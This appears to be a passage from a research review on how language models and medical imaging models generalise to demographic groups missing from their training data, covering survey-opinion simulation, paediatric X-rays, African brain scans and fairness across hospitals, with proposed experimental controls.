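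An older experiment suggests how much the similarity of the available groups can matter. In *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, Simmons and Savinov (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning it. They put up to six worked examples in the prompt, each describing a group of Americans and how warmly its members felt towards Democrats, Muslims, white Americans and others. The model then had to predict the same ratings for a different group.

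More examples reduced the average error, but almost only for non-Hispanic white groups. Simmons and Savinov suspect that this is because they chose the examples at random from survey data in which about three quarters of respondents were white and about an eighth were Black. At those rates, a white target group almost always gets at least one white example among the six, while a Black target group has a 45% chance of getting no Black example. They did not test this explanation by choosing examples that matched the target's race. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

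Pre-training data may also include the answers a model is asked to predict for a group missing from fine-tuning, since Pew publishes its results, often broken down by age and party. Llama-2-7B's poor score before fine-tuning suggests that it could not easily recall these answers, but fine-tuning might make them easier to recall. Suh and colleagues removed questions from their fine-tuning set that duplicated those in the test, but this does not address answers seen in pre-training. Researchers could settle this by testing the model on questions that pollsters first asked after its training data ended. This test is more urgent for newer models, whose training data may include the published survey datasets themselves.

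### When equal scores are weak evidence of transfer

Predicting one person's judgement is much harder than predicting a group's average, and this can make results for seen and unseen groups look alike. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict whether a particular person would find a social media post offensive. The prompt gives the person's region, country, age, gender and socioeconomic status. The model first estimates what share of people in general would be offended, then reasons about whether this person would be more or less offended than most, and then answers yes or no.

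One test used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on D3CODE, a dataset with raters from 21 countries. The training data excluded raters from Oceania and Brazil, raters over 50, raters whose gender is recorded as "other", and raters at one of ten socioeconomic levels. F1, in the table below, combines the share of "offensive" ratings that the model identifies with the share of its "offensive" answers that are right. Higher is better for every measure except squared error.

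| What the model predicts | Measure | Seen groups | Unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | F1 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| | Balanced accuracy | 0.546 | 0.556 |
| A group's view of a post | F1 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| | Balanced accuracy | 0.570 | 0.572 |
| | Squared error | 0.255 | 0.310 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.179 | 0.157 |
| All raters' view of a post | F1 | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| | Balanced accuracy | 0.632 | 0.628 |
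| | Squared error | 0.070 | 0.122 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.482 | 0.368 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model can generalise to unseen groups, though its estimates of how many people would be offended are less well calibrated for them. The yes-or-no scores are almost the same for seen and unseen groups, but a model that made no use of the rater's traits could produce the same result. No single trait explains more than 6.2% of the differences between people rating the same post. Across all their trained models and datasets, models that were not given the rater's traits had an average F1 of 0.357 for individual judgements, compared with 0.351 for those that reasoned about the traits.

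The worse calibration is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues point out that when a model predicts the average judgement of *n* raters, its squared error includes σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of individual judgements that the model cannot predict. Suppose σ² is 0.2 and each post has 20 raters from seen groups but 4 from unseen ones. This term is 0.01 for seen groups and 0.05 for unseen ones, which would account for most of the difference between 0.070 and 0.122. Researchers could remove this effect by scoring seen and unseen groups on the same number of raters per post.

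Naming a rater's traits can help for reasons unrelated to the rater's group. It made the models less likely to predict that nearly everyone would agree about a post, which improved their estimates of the overall share offended. On another dataset, with no groups held out, a trained model predicted whether each rater would be more or less offended than most. When Wang and colleagues replaced these predictions with ones the model had made for random posts, F1 for individual judgements rose from 0.474 to 0.492, so the original predictions added little there.

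### Flattened and stereotyped answers

A forecast can be right about a group's most common answer and still misrepresent the group. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measures how much the spread of opinion shrinks when a model answers as one survey respondent at a time. The most accurate model, a 70-billion-parameter one fine-tuned on the World Values Survey, gave the respondent's exact answer 57.9% of the time, but its answers had only half the standard deviation of the real ones. Their standard deviation was 70–87% of the real one for the five Western countries and 11% for Nigeria. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. The real average in Kenya was 3.44 on a ten-point scale where 1 means "never".

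Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model gives its single best guess for each person. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser with the same descriptions would keep about 31% of the spread on average, so Nigeria's 11% is low even by that standard. All twelve countries were in the fine-tuning data and only the questions were new, so predictions for a group can lose spread even when the model was tuned on that group.

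When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only on each group's most common answer, it scored 0.163 (lower is better), barely better than with no fine-tuning. Training on the full distribution of answers lowered the score to 0.106.

Models can also exaggerate differences between groups or assign them to the wrong groups. *Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) measures this separately from accuracy. It divides World Values Survey respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Its structure score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model's answers, and 0 if there is no relationship.

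Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, but the median structure score was only 0.06. A forecast that gave every group the same average answer was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations. The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4. Fine-tuning on Mexican survey data moved the answers closer to the Mexican average but did not improve the predicted differences between groups within Mexico.

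Da Silva and colleagues also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on subgroup answers, much as Suh and colleagues had done, and it was still weakest on structure. This is somewhat at odds with the heat maps, in which the fine-tuned model reproduced the human pattern. However, Da Silva and colleagues used a smaller model and defined groups by seven traits at once instead of one. Such narrow groups have few respondents each, and the noise in their survey figures would lower even a perfect model's structure score. The heat maps may therefore show that models can learn broad contrasts, such as young against old, without learning how several traits combine.

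Groups defined by how religious they are may be especially hard for models to simulate. *SimBench* (2025) found that models simulated specific groups less well than general populations. The score fell by 9.9 points when the prompt specified how religious the group was, about twice as much as for political views (5.0) or religious affiliation (4.8). Its questions were selected because groups differ a lot on them, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

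Stereotypes are a related risk, because a model that has no data on a group must rely on what it associates with the group's name. Wang and colleagues discuss an example in which the model correctly reasoned that a Canadian might take more offence at a post attacking Canadians, but also assumed that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offensive language. Such an assumption can be false even when the prediction is correct, and for an unseen group the fine-tuning data contain nothing that would correct it.

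### Controls that would isolate transfer

None of these experiments measures the zero-shot gap directly. To do so, and to find out where any transfer comes from, researchers could fine-tune three copies of a model on equal amounts of data:

1. One copy gets no data from the group of interest.
2. Another gets data only from that group.
3. The last gets the same data as the first, but with the group names shuffled, so that the answers of Democrats might appear under "Southerner" for one question and "Hindu" for the next.

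Comparing the first two copies gives the zero-shot gap. The third copy can learn the format and the typical answers to survey questions, but not how to use a group's name. If the third does as well as the first, fine-tuning has taught the first nothing useful about group names.

Simple forecasts made without a language model are also worth including as a comparison, a point *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) makes about simulated survey respondents in general. If other groups have already answered a question, the forecast can be the average of their answers or the answer of the most similar group. If the model is no more accurate than these forecasts, pollsters have little reason to use it.

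Age bands would be a good place to start, because none of them appears by name in the existing training data. Researchers would also have to remove young respondents from the figures for women, Southerners and every other group before calling young people unseen.

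## Tests of finished models on populations they were not built for

A hospital that buys a finished model cannot change its training data. It can only test the model on its own patients. Such tests come closest to real use, but the hospital's patients usually differ from those in the training data in several ways at once.

### Adult models used on children

Developers of medical imaging models often have no data from children. Children make up about 22% of the US population but just over 1% of public medical imaging data with recorded ages, according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), an article from Cincinnati Children's Hospital.

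Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, fine-tuned eight networks on about 12,000 chest X-rays of adults from VinDr-CXR, a dataset from Hanoi. They tested each network on other adults from the same dataset and on children from PediCXR, which comes from a Vietnamese children's hospital. The networks had to recognise pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumours, other diseases, and X-rays with no finding. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the five labels:

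| Network | Pre-trained on | Adults, last layer only | Children, last layer only | Adults, full fine-tuning | Children, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
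| CLIP | General images and text | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| DenseNet-121 | General images | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | General images | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Every network did at least 0.10 worse on children. This drop is not a zero-shot gap, because nobody fine-tuned the same networks on children for comparison.

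Unlike in the experiments of Alloula and colleagues, leaving the representation unchanged did not protect the missing group. Full fine-tuning raised the average score on children from 0.61 to 0.69, probably because half of these networks were pretrained on general images and had not yet learned the task on any population. With only the last layer fine-tuned, RAD-DINO scored 0.79 on children, while DINOv2, which has the same architecture, scored 0.57. Full fine-tuning did not help the three networks that were already best on children and made two of them slightly worse.

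Pre-training on X-rays does not guarantee good performance on children. BioViL-T was pre-trained on them but scored 0.39, which is worse than guessing, so it tended to rank children with a finding below children without it. Small numbers may partly explain this, since some findings are rare in the children's data and each of the five labels counts equally towards the average.

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that ran adult models on children without adapting them. All but two reported worse performance, and the models did worst on children under about two. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, for example, a network's outlines of various organs had Dice scores of 0.80 to 0.92 in adults but 0.07 to 0.65 in the youngest children. Thyroid software tested by Ha and colleagues did about as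 well in children as in adults, but those children had an average age of 15.

A few studies also trained a model on children's data, so their comparisons come closer to measuring a zero-shot gap. In one that Laborie and colleagues include, Rajaraman and colleagues trained networks to outline the lungs. For children under two, the network trained on children's data had a Dice score of 0.93, while networks trained with adult data scored between 0.64 and 0.88. From the age of two, adult data worked as well as children's data. Each age band had only 11 to 17 test images, so small differences may be due to chance.

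The gap was larger for hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer of early childhood. *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma* reports a Dice score of 0.55 for a model trained on adults and 0.86 for one trained on children. Some of that difference must come from the disease itself, which adults hardly ever get. The children's model also had an advantage because its training scans came from the same clinical trial as the test scans.

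### When the right answer depends on age

Sometimes a model measures correctly but applies a rule that doesn't fit the new population. Children normally have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do, so doctors use a higher limit to decide whether a child's heart is enlarged. Suppose the limit is 50% of the chest's width for adults and 60% for babies. A baby at 55% has a heart of normal size, but a model that has learned the adult rule will flag it as enlarged.

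In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect enlarged hearts on four mostly adult datasets, then tested them on X-rays of healthy children. Among children under 11, the models wrongly flagged younger children more often (a correlation of −0.93 between age and false alarms). Adjusting the contrast of the images to match the adult ones did not solve the problem.

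The representation should therefore retain information about age. Without it, the classifier might be unable to distinguish a healthy baby from an ill adult with the same heart ratio, and even labelled X-rays of babies could not correct the error.

Commercial software has the same weakness. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* tested a product on 2,273 X-rays of children and found it was right 87.5% of the time. Excluding enlarged hearts and children aged two or under raised its accuracy to 96.9%. A hospital could reasonably use such a product for older children with the check for enlarged hearts switched off.

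### One cut-off for every patient

Most of these tests report AUROC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients within a group. In use, a model also needs a cut-off, and developers usually set one for everybody. Suppose healthy patients in one group have scores that average 0 and ill patients have scores that average 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In another group, every score is 1 lower. With a cut-off of 1, the results are:

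| | AUROC | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| Second group | 0.92 | 50% | 2% |

Subtracting 1 from every score leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same while the model misses half of the ill patients. The earlier linear classifier is an extreme case because it called everyone in the unseen group ill, yet had a perfect AUROC of 1 for that group.

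Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, looked for this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. Each model was a single classification layer, trained to detect one of 13 findings, on top of one of nine frozen networks. They set each model's cut-off to catch 80% of positive cases in the validation data, then compared racial groups within two US hospitals.

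No model had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups in either hospital. But the false-alarm rate, the share of X-rays without the finding that a model wrongly flagged, differed significantly between groups in 107 of the models at the hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR and in 54 at the hospital that supplied CheXpert. In the median model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

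Fewer false alarms often came with more missed disease. Among patients under 40 in the first hospital, the median false-alarm rate was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for white patients, but the models caught only 50% of positive cases among Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70% among white patients.

These racial groups were all in the training data, so the study does not measure transfer to a missing group. It does give evidence against class-conditional invariance. False-alarm rates differed by 12 points between two groups, and the total variation distance between those groups' healthy patients must be at least that large, after allowing for chance. But when Alloula and colleagues varied the racial mix of the fine-tuning data for one finding in X-rays from the same hospital, it made little difference. This is therefore probably another case of separation without sensitivity,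 where the groups differ but the mix of groups in the fine-tuning data has little effect.

The evidence for equal rankings is limited. In the first hospital, a typical model's AUROCs had to differ by about 0.08 to reach significance, and the typical observed difference was 0.06. Lotfinia and colleagues note that a non-significant difference may still be real. Age is an exception to the finding, since the AUROC differed significantly between adult age bands in 64 of the 117 models.

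Moving the cut-off takes much less work than retraining, but it still requires labelled cases from the group. It may not be enough for children. Laborie and colleagues describe a study by Shin and colleagues in which a commercial product had AUROCs of at least 0.97 for four findings in children. At the adult cut-off, however, it detected only half of the pneumothorax cases in the youngest children. Lowering the cut-off from 15 to 11 on the product's 100-point scale raised this to 60%.

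### Brain scans from African hospitals

*Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas et al., 2026) tested four foundation models whose developers had not reported using any of the test datasets. One task was to distinguish people with dementia from healthy people, using MRI scans of 50 people from Nigeria and 97 from the US. The other was to outline brain tumours in 146 scans from sub-Saharan Africa and 150 from the Netherlands.

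For dementia, they trained a last layer on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, using five random splits. They also tried low-rank adapters on two of the models. For tumours, they trained a new outlining network on top of two frozen models. The other two, MedSAM2 and Medical-SAM2, needed no training because they outline whatever lies inside a box the user draws.

| Task and model | African scans | US or Dutch scans |
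|---|---|---|
| **Dementia (AUROC)** | | |
| Network trained from scratch | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BrainIAC, last layer / adapters | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 0.81 |
| 3DINO, last layer / adapters | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| MedSAM2, last layer | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Medical-SAM2, last layer | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| **Tumour outlines (Dice, one type of MRI image)** | | |
| Network trained from scratch | 0.55 | 0.62 |
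| BrainIAC with trained outlining network | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 3DINO with trained outlining network | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| MedSAM2, given a box | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Medical-SAM2, given a box | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Adapters improved the dementia results by only 0.01 or 0.02 in either population. Results on African scans are sometimes better and sometimes worse than on other scans, and Mouheb and colleagues conclude that most of the models have no built-in bias against African patients. They suspect the real disadvantage is the amount of data. Adding 625 Dutch scans to the training data raised BrainIAC's Dice score on Dutch tumours from 0.62 to 0.80.

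That conclusion is plausible, but the dementia data are weak evidence for it. With 50 people, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, which is larger than most of the differences in the table. The Nigerian patients and healthy controls also differed substantially in age, so a model could separate them partly by recognising older brains. This might explain why even a network trained from scratch on 25 scans reached 0.85.

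The study also differs from most of the earlier experiments in which stage of training lacked the subgroup. African scans were probably rare or missing in pre-training, but the last layers, adapters and outlining networks were all trained on them. Only the two models that work from a box had no training on the African data, and one did better on African scans while the other did worse. Mouheb and colleagues drew the boxes from the correct outlines, so these models did not have to find the tumour. In practice, a doctor would have to draw the box by hand.

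### Fairness that stays behind at the first hospital

Even a model that treats familiar groups equally in one hospital may not do so in another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, 2023) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, some with methods meant to make them fairer, and tested them on five other X-ray datasets. For diseases, they measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients that a model misses.

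Models that were more accurate on the population they were built for were also more accurate on other populations. Fairness was much less consistent. The correlation between fairness on the original population and fairness on other populations was 0.98 for detecting effusion, compared across age groups. For detecting pneumothorax, compared across combined groups of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that looked fairer on the original population tended to be less fair on others. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in 3 more.

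In one of their examples, a model trained on CheXpert gave ill men and ill women a false "no finding" about equally often. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points. No one could have predicted from the CheXpert results that the rate would rise more for women.

Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose between models of similar accuracy. Choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps in the other datasets than choosing the model that was fairest on the original hospital's data. Adversarial training did best among the six training methods, even though it often leaves much of this information in the representation. A possible reason is that models use sex or age as a shortcut for predicting disease, and the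 shortcut is fitted to one hospital's patients.

The result is an average over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. The published p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ is far too small for a comparison of that size, and was probably calculated from the 1,000 random resamples that Yang and colleagues drew from their results. The advice does not apply to enlarged hearts, where the right answer depends on age.

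### Comparisons that would separate the group from the hospital

When a model moves to a new population, the scanner, the mix of diseases and the labels usually change along with the patients. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes a network that identified almost perfectly which of four datasets a chest X-ray came from. It also reports that models did much worse on the other datasets than on the one they were trained on. A network that fails on children from a new hospital might therefore have failed on adults from that hospital too.

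Differences between hospitals can create an apparent difference between groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled their test patients from two hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant difference in AUROC between racial groups, but none did within either hospital. The hospitals had contributed different proportions of each group.

Disease mix can be just as misleading. In a study by Hardie and colleagues, as reported by Laborie and colleagues, a deep network found 95.5% of lung nodules in adults but only 53.1% in children. The children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm across, against 11.0 mm in adults. Researchers could account for this by comparing detection rates for nodules of the same size. The African tumour scans have a similar problem, since about a third of them show something other than a glioma, the only type of tumour in the Dutch set.

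The labels also differ. For the adult X-rays that Inácio and colleagues used in training, a disease counted as present if any of three radiologists reported it, but a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray. The same radiologists could label a random sample from both datasets to remove this difference.

Separating age from hospital takes more than one extra test. Suppose a network trained on adults from hospital A has these AUROCs, alongside a network trained on equally many children from hospital A:

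| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, hospital A | Adults, hospital A | 0.92 |
| Adults, hospital A | Adults, hospital B | 0.86 |
| Adults, hospital A | Children, hospital B | 0.79 |
| Children, hospital A | Children, hospital B | 0.82 |

In this invented case, the total drop is 0.13, about what Inácio and colleagues found for the best networks. Of that, 0.06 comes from changing hospitals and would affect adults too. Only 0.03 is the zero-shot gap for children. The other 0.04 would remain even if the training data included children, perhaps because their X-rays are harder to read or their labels are less reliable.

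Researchers could run part of this comparison with existing data. According to Yang and colleagues' figures, the NIH and PadChest datasets each contain over 5,000 X-rays of patients up to 18, so researchers could train a network on the adults in one dataset and test it on children from the same hospital. They would have to avoid RAD-DINO, because its developers pre-trained it on both datasets. That pre-training probably included X-rays of some children, which may have contributed to RAD-DINO's good result when Inácio and colleagues tested it. The children in NIH and PadChest are also mostly older, with almost no infants, so these data could not establish how well a network performs on children under two.
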